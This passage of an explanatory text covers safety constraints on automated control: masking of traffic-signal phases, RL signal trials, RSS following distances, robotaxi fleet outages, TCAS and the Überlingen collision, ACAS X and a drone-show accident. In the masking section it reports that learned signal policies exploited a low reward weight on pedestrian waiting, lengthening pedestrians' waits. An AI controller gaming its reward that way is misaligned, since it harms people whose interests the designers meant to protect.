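The monitor works the same way whether the commands come from a timetable or a neural network. If a policy commanded green for the north and the west together, the monitor would let both lamps stay lit only briefly. Many monitors also react when a yellow is too short or a signal has no lamp lit. They do not measure traffic, so a queue standing in the crossing or a pedestrian who has waited ten minutes for a green does not trigger them as long as the lamps follow a permitted pattern.

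### Masking forbidden phases

A conflict monitor is a last resort, since every intervention puts the junction out of normal service. A learned controller should therefore not request a forbidden change in the first place. Müller and Sabatelli achieve this with action masking. The policy gives each of the eight phases a probability, π(i). A table of traffic rules supplies a mask mᵢ, which is 1 if phase i may come next and 0 if it may not, given the current phase and how long it has lasted. The controller then draws the next phase from

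π′(i) = mᵢπ(i) / Σⱼ mⱼπ(j).

Suppose phase 3 is running and the policy gives probabilities of 0.5 to phase 7, 0.3 to staying in phase 3 and 0.2 to phase 1. The rules forbid a direct change from 3 to 7, because cars from the west and east must first leave the junction during the all-red phase 1. The mask removes phase 7, and the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4. Once phase 3 has reached its maximum length, the mask removes it as well. A separate program, not the policy, switches the lamps to show the chosen phase with the required timing.

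Müller and Sabatelli compared masking with a safety layer, which lets the policy request any action and then ignores illegal requests. They trained five policies with each method on simulated afternoon rush-hour traffic at the Lemgo junction. Both methods allow only legal sequences, so the comparison was of how well the policies learned. All five masked policies did well, but two of the five with the safety layer stopped improving while their results were still poor. Three of the masked policies reached a good score in about 2.4 million steps, while three with the safety layer took 4.3 million. Müller and Sabatelli attribute the difference to the masked policies having fewer actions to explore.

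They report that the best three masked policies scored about 6% better than the best three with the safety layer. This comparison understates the difference because it leaves out the two failures. Averaged over all five, the masked policies scored about 25% better.

Pedestrians, however, waited longer with masking than with the safety layer, an average of 18.7 seconds versus 14.1 for the best three policies. The reward gave a pedestrian's wait a quarter of the weight of a vehicle's, and the masked policies were better at exploiting this. The mask protects people who are already crossing but doesn't limit how long others wait to start.

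A second set of rules dealt with behaviour that was legal but irritating. The policies sometimes ended a green, held everyone at red and then gave the same drivers green again because new cars had arrived during the red. Masking these sequences made training more consistent but reduced performance by about as much as the earlier masking had improved it for the best three policies. Each added rule can reduce performance in this way, even if it makes the junction more predictable for drivers.

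The mask gives a strong guarantee, but only about the order and timing of the lamps, and only if the table of rules is correct. Drivers must still resolve partial conflicts, such as left turns, themselves.

### Safety rules in training

*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) takes its safety rules from American guidelines on when drivers may turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic. One guideline treats such turns as unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of the oncoming cars (the speed that 15% of them exceed) is above 45 mph. The paper builds these rules into reinforcement learning in several ways. The action version checks each choice and turns the left-turn signal red if the turn would be unsafe. The loss version changes the quantity that training minimises, so that the network learns to prefer safe choices. The reward version subtracts points for unsafe choices.

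The tests used a simulator with deliberately aggressive drivers, who sometimes ignored cars already in the junction. In one comparison, averaged over ten runs, an RL controller trained only to reduce delay cut it by 61% compared with fixed timings, but had 24.5 collisions per run, against 7.0 with fixed timings. The action version cut delay by 39% and had 0.2 collisions per run. The reward version had almost the same delay as the action version and no collisions. The loss version cut delay by 52% but had 3.8 collisions per run.

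Zero collisions in ten runs don't establish that the reward version is the safest, because its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per run. It is also a soft constraint, like the collision penalty for the factory robots. The action version enforces its rule at every step, whatever the policy has learned.

Du and colleagues expected the action version to prevent every collision, but some remained, all involving yellow lights. In one case, a car turned left on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. In another, a car entered on yellow and was still in the junction when its light turned red and conflicting traffic started moving. All-red time is meant to prevent the second case. The left-turn rules did not cover that hazard, so a filter could enforce them perfectly and still miss it. Du and colleagues left yellow and red timing for later work.

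### Four obstacles to deployment

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had deployed an RL signal controller. They named four obstacles: detection errors, communication failures, compliance with rules, and varied road users. In *Sim2Signal* (2026), Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much some of these problems matter. They trained controllers in one traffic simulator and moved them to a second, altered one that stood in for the real world. They tried 18 remedies on ten road networks in the United States, Germany and China.

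Detection errors matter because most policies choose phases from queue lengths or vehicle positions, which a simulator supplies without error. On the street, detectors in the road surface wear out, and cameras lose accuracy at night and in bad weather. In a survey that Chen and colleagues cite, 67% of papers named no source for their data. When Al Rafi and colleagues simulated failed detectors, the loss in performance was modest, but even the best remedy often increased it.

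Communication failures affect controllers that rely on data from their neighbours. Chen and colleagues report that agencies lose data or receive it late when radio signals are weak. Al Rafi and colleagues tested a different delay, between a controller's decision and the change of lights, which occurs where signals show drivers a countdown. Delays of 20 to 60 seconds reduced performance more than any other change they tested. Training with the delay helped little, but predicting what the traffic would be when the decision took effect recovered most of the lost performance.

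Al Rafi and colleagues applied American signal rules only in the second simulator, so the controllers had been trained without them. Some versions of the rules forbade about 43% of phase changes, yet the loss of performance was among the smallest in the study. Masking the forbidden changes reduced the loss further. This suggests that designers would gain little by loosening the safety rules, at least at the two American sites where the team could test them.

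The fourth obstacle has had less attention. Of 160 papers in the survey, three included vehicles other than private ones and only one included pedestrians. *Sim2Signal* also covers only vehicles. A policy trained without pedestrians may work well with a mask that protects crossing times, but its training did not reward giving pedestrians a green promptly.

### Trials on real streets

Chen and colleagues' claim that nobody had deployed RL was doubtful when they made it, unless they meant permanent use. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the British company VivaCity describes an RL system that had controlled three live junctions in Greater Manchester by 2020. By 2021 a single agent controlled five junctions along one road. At another stage of the project, the company tested the system at one junction from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. without constant human monitoring.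 VivaCity reports early results of 30% shorter journeys on key routes, but doesn't say how many days the results cover.

A pilot in Cambridge compared VivaCity's system with a stronger baseline, MOVA, an established British system that adapts signals to traffic. Engineers had recalibrated MOVA beforehand. VivaCity says the comparison was independent. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local public programme, motor traffic journey times were similar under the two systems. The new cameras detected pedestrians and cyclists better. Connecting Cambridgeshire describes the software as machine learning but doesn't specify RL.

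The results may differ because the systems that RL replaced were not equally well tuned. VivaCity itself notes that SCOOT, another common system, often loses up to 30% of its performance over time because recalibration is expensive. An RL controller that replaces a neglected system can therefore show a large gain, some of which engineers might have achieved by recalibrating the old one.

In Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA used RL to control the signals at a junction in Lemgo. The institute's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022) calls this a world first, which is hard to reconcile with the Manchester trials. The 30-month project was meant to cover ten sets of signals, but fitting the equipment took so much work that the team equipped only one. Vehicles' travel times fell by about 10%.

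*KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen* (Müller, 2024) describes how the team compared RL with conventional control in nine pairs of periods with similar amounts of traffic, each period lasting from one to several hours. Cameras measured travel times near the junction, and Google's location data confirmed a reduction up to 300 m away. Nine pairs are few, and a random schedule would have been more convincing than periods picked by the researchers. Still, the Google data make it less likely that the policy had merely moved the queue out of the cameras' view.

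A safety layer enforced the signal rules throughout. Communication was the weak point, as Chen and colleagues had warned. The team could not lay permanent cables to the sensors, and its first wireless link kept failing, so it switched to a more stable frequency. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA returned to simulation for its next project, *Project KISLEK*, which covered several linked junctions in Bremerhaven. The project ran from June 2024 to December 2025 and again included a separate safety controller.

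A trial in China covered more junctions but gave the model less control. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a language model with three billion parameters, first on 3,000 traffic situations with answers approved by human experts and then in a simulated road network. They tested it at ten junctions in the business district of a large, unnamed city. The model and human operators alternated weekly for six weeks, and the researchers measured queues on weekdays from 4 p.m. to 7.30 p.m. With the model, the average queue was 9.3% shorter and the longest queue was 4.4% shorter. Operators' daily work fell from more than two hours to just over half an hour.

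Zou and colleagues write that regulations and safety requirements ruled out direct control by the model. Another program forecast the next day's traffic, the model drafted a timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority checked and approved it. The model adjusted signals in real time only during incidents, under supervision. The trial therefore shows that a learned model can help people plan signals, but it provides little evidence about how safe the model would be alone. Alternating weeks is a better design than picking similar hours, but each method had at most fifteen evenings. Zou and colleagues also give no figures for collisions or near misses.

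The supervision was justified because the model chose the recorded response only 85% of the time in a test based on traffic managers' records of incidents, such as crashes and blocked crossings. The model could choose only from permitted phases, so a wrong answer would not have produced conflicting greens, but it could have sent more cars towards a crash.

The size of the improvement again depends on the comparison. In one of the team's simulations, of traffic in the city of Jinan, the average travel time was 453 seconds with fixed timings and 270 with the model. But it was 274 with MaxPressure, a simple rule that favours the directions with the greatest build-up of traffic. When CoLight, an RL controller, had been trained on a different road network, the average was 472 seconds, worse than with fixed timings. When it had been trained on the Jinan traffic, the average was 272.

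Recent simulations also show larger gains than the Lemgo and Chinese trials. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports delays 11–32% shorter than under optimised conventional control at one simulated junction with a full set of realistic phases. Delay is only the time lost to waiting and slowing down, so cutting it by 30% can shorten the whole trip by much less. If a two-minute trip includes 40 seconds of delay, it becomes 10% shorter.

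## Driverless car fleets: safe distance and safe stopping

The operator of a driverless taxi fleet controls its own cars but not the traffic around them. It can't reserve road space the way a warehouse controller reserves cells, so each car must keep a distance that stays safe even if the driver in front brakes hard. If a car can't continue, the usual safe state is to stop. But a stopped car obstructs a public road, and a fault shared by many cars can leave a hundred of them stopped in traffic at once.

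### The worst case behind a following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start by ruling out absolute safety. A car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it, and it could avoid being surrounded only by staying parked. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead aims for a driverless car that never causes an accident and is careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, and the first is not to hit anyone from behind.

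The safe distance is calculated for the worst case that the rule's assumptions allow. The front car brakes at B, the hardest braking assumed for it. The rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ, then brakes at only b, the gentlest braking the rule permits.

During the response time, the rear car covers v₁ρ + ½aρ², where v₁ is its speed at the start, and it speeds up to v₁ + aρ. Braking from that speed takes another (v₁ + aρ)²/2b. The front car, which starts at speed v₂, travels v₂²/2B before it stops. The gap at the start must make up the difference:

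d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B

If the result is negative, any gap is enough.

The formula needs to compare only the places where the cars stop, because the gap between them is smallest either at the start or at the end. The rear car brakes later and more gently, so once the front car is the slower of the two, it stays slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes, reaching 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 m to stop, or 65.4 m in all. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe gap is 40.4 m.

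### What the rule assumes about other drivers

If the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap falls to 12.8 m. But if its designer assumes 8 m/s² and worn tyres allow only 4 m/s², a rear car following at 12.8 m hits the car in front about two seconds after the braking starts, at a closing speed of nearly 11 m/s.

A car's designer can test that car's brakes, but it is harder to know how sharply the car in front can brake. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m, and a car 40.4 m behind hits it at about 6 m/s even though the rear car braked exactly as the rule requires. A front car that crashes into a lorry can stop even faster.

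If the designer assumed nothing about the front car's braking and allowed for it stopping instantly, the safe gap would be the rear car's full stopping distance of 65.4 m. With cars 5 m long, a lane at 20 m/s could then carry about 1,000 cars an hour, compared with about 1,600 with gaps of 40.4 m and 4,000 with gaps of 12.8 m. Learned cruise control faces the same trade-off between road capacity and safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these determine what every driver may assume about the others. They also suggest different values for robotic cars, human drivers, and wet or icy roads.

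RSS also requires the rear car to respond when the gap becomes too short. After the response time, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it is standing still, it must not set off. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions starts from the moment when the gap first became unsafe, which must come before any collision. The gap was still d at that moment, which is enough for the worst case, so a car that responds as required stops in time.

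The distance between two moving cars is a coupled constraint, but under RSS the rear car can satisfy it alone, provided the front car stays within the assumed limits. When several cars are nearby, the driverless car calculates a limit on its own acceleration for each of them and obeys the strictest. This would not work if the rules also required a car to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another at the same time.

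*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the part of RSS that covers following another car in a lane, and gives a computer-checked proof that the modelled cars never collide. It uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof carries over to program code generated from the model. It does not establish that real cars brake as the model assumes, so the paper also derives monitors that measure how far simulated cars depart from the model.

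RSS applies regardless of how a car chooses its actions, so engineers can also use it to check a learned policy. But it is mainly meant to keep cars from causing collisions, and a car that stays stopped in a traffic lane for hours can still comply with the following-distance rule.

### Stopping in a live lane

The formula requires a larger gap when the car in front is stationary. At 20 m/s, the rear car in the example needs 65.4 m, compared with 40.4 m behind a moving car. At the same speed, a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 80 m to stop, even without accelerating first, and will have to swerve or hit the stationary car if they notice it from any closer.

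A driverless car that cannot finish a trip should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the term's definition in SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs in level 3, in which a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, in which the car manages without one, if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not.

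A parking space or the hard shoulder would be a safer place to stop, but the car has to keep driving to reach it. A car that has lost only its connection to the operator may be able to get there. If its steering or main sensors have failed, stopping where it is may be the least dangerous choice.

Stopping can also endanger the passenger. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes how two vandals attacked an immobilised Waymo taxi in San Francisco for about ten minutes with a man inside. He could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, whereas a human driver might have driven away.

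### San Francisco: a queue for confirmation

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. The worker advises the car but does not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

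Waymo (2026) gave this timeline in reply to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees driverless passenger services. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots.

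A queue like this can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The backlog then grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the last in line will wait seven and a half minutes. Waymo has not published its actual capacity, and at a hearing in March 2026 its representatives declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it has per car.

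Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But between noon and 11 p.m., the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says that some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that in over 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself; crews had to retrieve the rest manually.

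The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts 63 such retrievals in its summary of the March hearing. The summary also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be the number of stops, because only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area during those hours.

Neither Waymo's reply nor the SFCTA summary records any injuries, but at least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Crash-rate statistics would not capture these incidents because they involved no collisions.

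Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Other experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, but Waymo mentions only the backlog in its explanation.

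Some of the stationary cars blocked one another. Smith notes that clearing such a jam may require releasing the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the operator's system treats each car as independent. This is the same kind of deadlock as in the warehouse aisle, except that the cars had no common controller to decide which should go first.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there make fewer of the confirmation requests it introduced as a precaution in its early days. With fewer confirmations, cars are less likely to block a junction but more likely to cross one because of an error that a person would have caught. Waymo told the regulator that the event called for no new rules.

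### Wuhan: a hundred cars at once

The outage in Wuhan, in central China, was more sudden. Police began to receive reports at 8.57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours.

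Police said that nobody was injured and blamed a system failure. The Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网) gives the most specific explanation. Its *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy that stopped them where they were. Many were on ring roads, and several drivers could not avoid hitting them from behind. Emergency buttons and telephones inside the cars did not bring effective help.

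This account is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it officially. As late as July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star.

If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, they did what their designers intended. Ocado's warehouse robots are also designed to stop when they lose their connection. This works well there because the floor is closed to people and the controller can keep other robots away. The Wuhan ring road was open to other drivers at nine in the evening, and they had no controller to warn them about the stopped cars.

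Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan. In late April, Bloomberg reported that China had also stopped issuing new permits for cars that drive without human intervention. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that companies could no longer enlarge their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities, though Baidu's rivals continued their existing services. Regulators also told local governments to carry out safety reviews.

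The evidence for the halt is fairly good but unofficial. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, the ministries did not answer its questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. In July Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed sources, that permits had gradually resumed after the review ended in late June. By October the carmaker Xpeng had announced a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). The licence confirms that permits were available by then, but it is not evidence of the earlier halt.

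凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that Apollo Go was operating again in three districts of Wuhan by 3 August. A mandatory national standard, whose final draft was ready in June, may bring a more lasting change. Under the draft, if a car's connection is unstable or remote help fails, its on-board system must determine a reasonable response, and the operator may not leave the problem to remote staff.

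### The Fourth of July: cars without charge

In the third case, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic in and around the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, after the Independence Day fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge in 2026. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them away. At least two others drove over lit fireworks elsewhere in the city, and one of them caught fire. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports no injuries.

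A stationary electric car still uses power for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these draw 2 kW and the car has 6 kWh left, it can wait for three hours. After that it cannot move even if the road ahead is clear, and a tow truck has to reach it through the same traffic jam. Stopping was therefore safe only for a limited time, which was shortest for cars that had started the evening with little charge.

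It is unclear how much of the jam Waymo caused. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that immobilised driverless cars had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill. Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo. But Barmann says traffic was congested before the cars made it worse. Waymo replied by listing other large events that its service had handled, such as World Cup matches, but did not explain what had gone wrong.

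Lurie asked the state for rules on major events and emergencies that would require companies to share more operational information with cities and prove in advance that they can keep traffic moving. He did not ask for a ban at such events. The advance proof would resemble the acceptance tests that a buyer might demand for a warehouse fleet, but it would have to include hundreds of cars and a crowd.

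### Failures that cars share

The companies, police and city officials did not attribute any of the three incidents to reinforcement learning. In San Francisco in December, the reported problem was too little remote help to meet demand. In Wuhan, it was a system failure, probably involving the connection to the cloud. Waymo gave no cause for the Fourth of July incident. A car with a learned policy could fail in the same ways if it relied on the same services.

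Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event disables several components that would otherwise fail separately. Suppose that each of 100 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping unexpectedly in a given hour. If the cars fail independently, the chance that all 100 stop in the same hour is

(1/1,000)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻³⁰⁰,

which is zero for all practical purposes.

Now suppose that a tenth of those stops come from a cloud service that all the cars use. Engineers often call this share β. The chance that the whole fleet stops in a given hour is then at least

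β × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,

or about once in 14 months of continuous operation. Each car still stops as often as before, so statistics on individual cars would look the same in both fleets. Making the cars themselves ten times more reliable would not help either, because the failure of the cloud service would still stop all of them.

A hundred cars that stop at the same time also do more damage than a hundred that stop on different days. One stopped car blocks one lane, and a remote worker or a tow truck can deal with it. When a hundred stop at once, there aren't enough remote workers and tow trucks for them all, and the cars may block the routes that help would take.

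The San Francisco power cut shows that a shared cause can come from outside the fleet and can also impair the recovery. The cut darkened traffic signals, which led the cars to request confirmations. It also affected Waymo's facilities, so the company had begun sending cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m., two hours before the requests piled up. A safety analysis that multiplied the probabilities of a dark signal, a slow answer and a depot without power would have badly underestimated the risk, because the fire that caused the power cut made all three more likely.

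Shared software can have the same effect without any outage, because a fault in one car, unlike a mistake by one human driver, can require taking all of them off the road. In May 2026, Waymo temporarily suspended all its freeway service because of trouble in construction zones, according to Barmann. On 17 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). The ban covered only California, but Waymo paused freeway driving in all five areas where it offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

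Sharing also has an advantage, because an operator that finds a fault can correct it in every car with one update. A bad update would reach every car too, which is a reason to install each update on a few cars first. The operator also needs to know what happens when all its cars use the fallback at the same time. After the December power cut, Koopman suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials to take part.

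## Aircraft, trains and power grids

Unlike a driverless taxi, an airliner in flight cannot stop when something fails. A train at full speed may need more than a kilometre to stop, and a power grid can stop only by cutting off its customers. Operators of these systems therefore keep wide safety margins and install a second mechanism in case the first fails.

### Separation in the air

Air traffic controllers typically keep cruising airliners at least 1,000 feet (305 m) apart vertically or 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) apart horizontally. A pair of aircraft needs to meet only one of these minima. When designers test safety systems, they count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A pair can violate the separation rule well before it gets that close.

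*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection. The first is the design of the airspace, in which eastbound and westbound aircraft fly at different altitudes. In the second, controllers separate individual aircraft by radio. The third is an onboard system that works independently of the controllers and is most active in the final minute before a possible collision. On most airliners this is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).

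TCAS exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time left until the closest approach, which is roughly

τ = distance / closing speed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accident account *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the alert thresholds for altitudes above 20,000 feet. The crew receives a traffic alert, a prompt to look for the other aircraft, 48 seconds before closest approach. At 35 seconds, they receive a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Two jets flying head-on at 250 m/s each would be 24 km apart at the first threshold and 17.5 km apart at the second.

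To choose an advisory, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing the pilot five seconds to react. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest approach. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that achieves a required minimum separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the minimum is 400 feet. Stopping the climb would not provide this, so TCAS advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, although 2,500 would give more separation.

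If both aircraft have the system, they must not choose the same direction. The one with the lower transponder address (a number that identifies its radio equipment) chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". The other may then pick any advisory compatible with that message. A crew that reacts in five seconds and climbs at 1,500 feet per minute gains roughly 700 feet in the 35 seconds available. If the other crew descends at the same rate, the aircraft end up about 1,400 feet further apart. If both climb at that rate, they gain no separation.

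Simulations that Katz and colleagues cite suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its instructions.

### Two commands over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev passenger aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. The only controller working there had to keep moving between two screens about three metres apart to deal with an unexpected arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call Zurich, but could not get through.

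According to the FAA timeline, both crews received a traffic alert at 21:34:42. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. After another seven seconds, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet, gaining almost no separation, and collided at 34,890 feet at 21:35:32. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

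The mistake could still have been corrected in those last 36 seconds. TCAS strengthened both advisories, to a faster descent for the Boeing and a faster climb for the Tupolev. The Boeing's crew reported by radio that they were descending on a TCAS advisory, but the controller was busy at the other screen. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew to look for traffic at two o'clock (ahead and to the right), but the Boeing was coming from the left.

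The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) names two immediate causes in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004): the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. It also blames the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, while the Boeing's operator trained its crews to put TCAS first.

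The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. Under the controller's instructions, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level, and under TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. The two TCAS computers coordinated correctly with each other, but one crew was following the controller instead.

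The same conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller who had confused two flight numbers told a Boeing 747 to descend, and its crew complied despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The other aircraft was descending on its own TCAS advisory. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision, but the 747's last sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Pilots must now give a resolution advisory priority over a controller's instructions, and controllers must stop giving separation instructions once a crew reports an advisory.

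### ACAS X: a table solved in advance

TCAS consists of many hand-written rules, and a change to one can affect collision risk and false alarms in ways that are hard to predict. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules for choosing an advisory with a table of numbers. For vertical advisories, each entry covers one combination of relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time left before they lose horizontal separation. The entry gives a value for each available advisory, and the system picks the advisory with the highest value.

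Engineers calculate the values by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of advisory a in situation s, and R is the immediate reward, which is negative for a collision or an alert. P is the probability of each next situation s′, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available in s′. The probabilities allow for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond late.

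Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 5 for an alert. If waiting leaves a 0.3% risk of collision and an immediate alert reduces it to 0.1%, the average penalty is 3 points for waiting and 1 + 5 = 6 for alerting, so the system waits. If the risks are 2% and 0.2%, the average penalties are 20 and 7, so it alerts. The real table has some features that a rule-writer might not have thought of. When an approaching aircraft is at almost the same altitude but some way off, it is often better to wait until it becomes clear which aircraft will pass above. When a collision is so close that no manoeuvre would help, the table gives no advisory.

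This is a soft constraint, like the collision penalty for the factory robots, since enough avoided alerts can outweigh a small risk of collision. ACAS X is easier to trust because the table does not change in flight. As *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains, engineers solve the problem beforehand and load the finished values onto the aircraft. They can then test the exact table that the aircraft will use. Some requirements also stay outside the optimisation. For instance, if another aircraft has sent "Do Not Climb", ACAS X adds a large penalty to every climbing advisory when it chooses an advisory.

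Testing took years. The models of how aircraft behave near one another were based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Engineers spent 15 months alternately testing the logic in simulation and adjusting it. For the airliner version, ACAS Xa, they flew 279 scripted encounters and then ran a nine-month trial on ordinary flights, which showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software still needed changes. Simulating encounters at their natural frequency would be a slow way to find rare failures, because observing a one-in-a-billion event requires billions of simulated encounters. Engineers therefore simulate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then correct the statistics for this.

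Reinforcement learning is used here mainly for testing. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the simulated surroundings and searches for the most likely way to make the avoidance system fail. Its mistakes can waste computing time or miss a failure, but the algorithm does not steer real aircraft. Researchers have also used deep reinforcement learning to produce the avoidance logic itself, an approach Katz and colleagues describe as often brittle and in need of careful tuning. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) mentions another use of machine learning, a neural network that approximates the table to save storage, and efforts to verify such networks mathematically. An approximation may differ from the tested table, so it needs its own checks.

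Even a well-tested collision-avoidance system protects aircraft only in the situations where it is designed to act. In January 2025, a regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington's Reagan airport. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) explains that TCAS gives no resolution advisories, or instructions to climb or descend, below 1,100 feet above ground in a climb or 900 feet in a descent. The system worked as designed, giving the jet's crew a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory. Investigators said that newer versions of ACAS X could have significantly reduced the risk, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

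### Five hundred drones over a lake

Drones in a light show fly much closer together than airliners. An operator typically calculates all the flight paths beforehand so that no two drones collide, then sends each drone its path. A geofence, a boundary set in software, is meant to keep the drones away from the audience. Like a warehouse plan, the planned flight paths prevent collisions only if every drone has the right path and starts from the right place.

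Neither condition held at Lake Eola in Orlando on 21 December 2024. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a show of 500 drones weighing about a kilogram each. A few had not accepted the launch data, and the crew got the whole fleet onto the network only about five minutes before the start, then rebooted it. All but two drones reported as ready, and the crew removed those two. But nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. As the drones moved to their first formation, some collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience and seriously injured a child in the face and chest.

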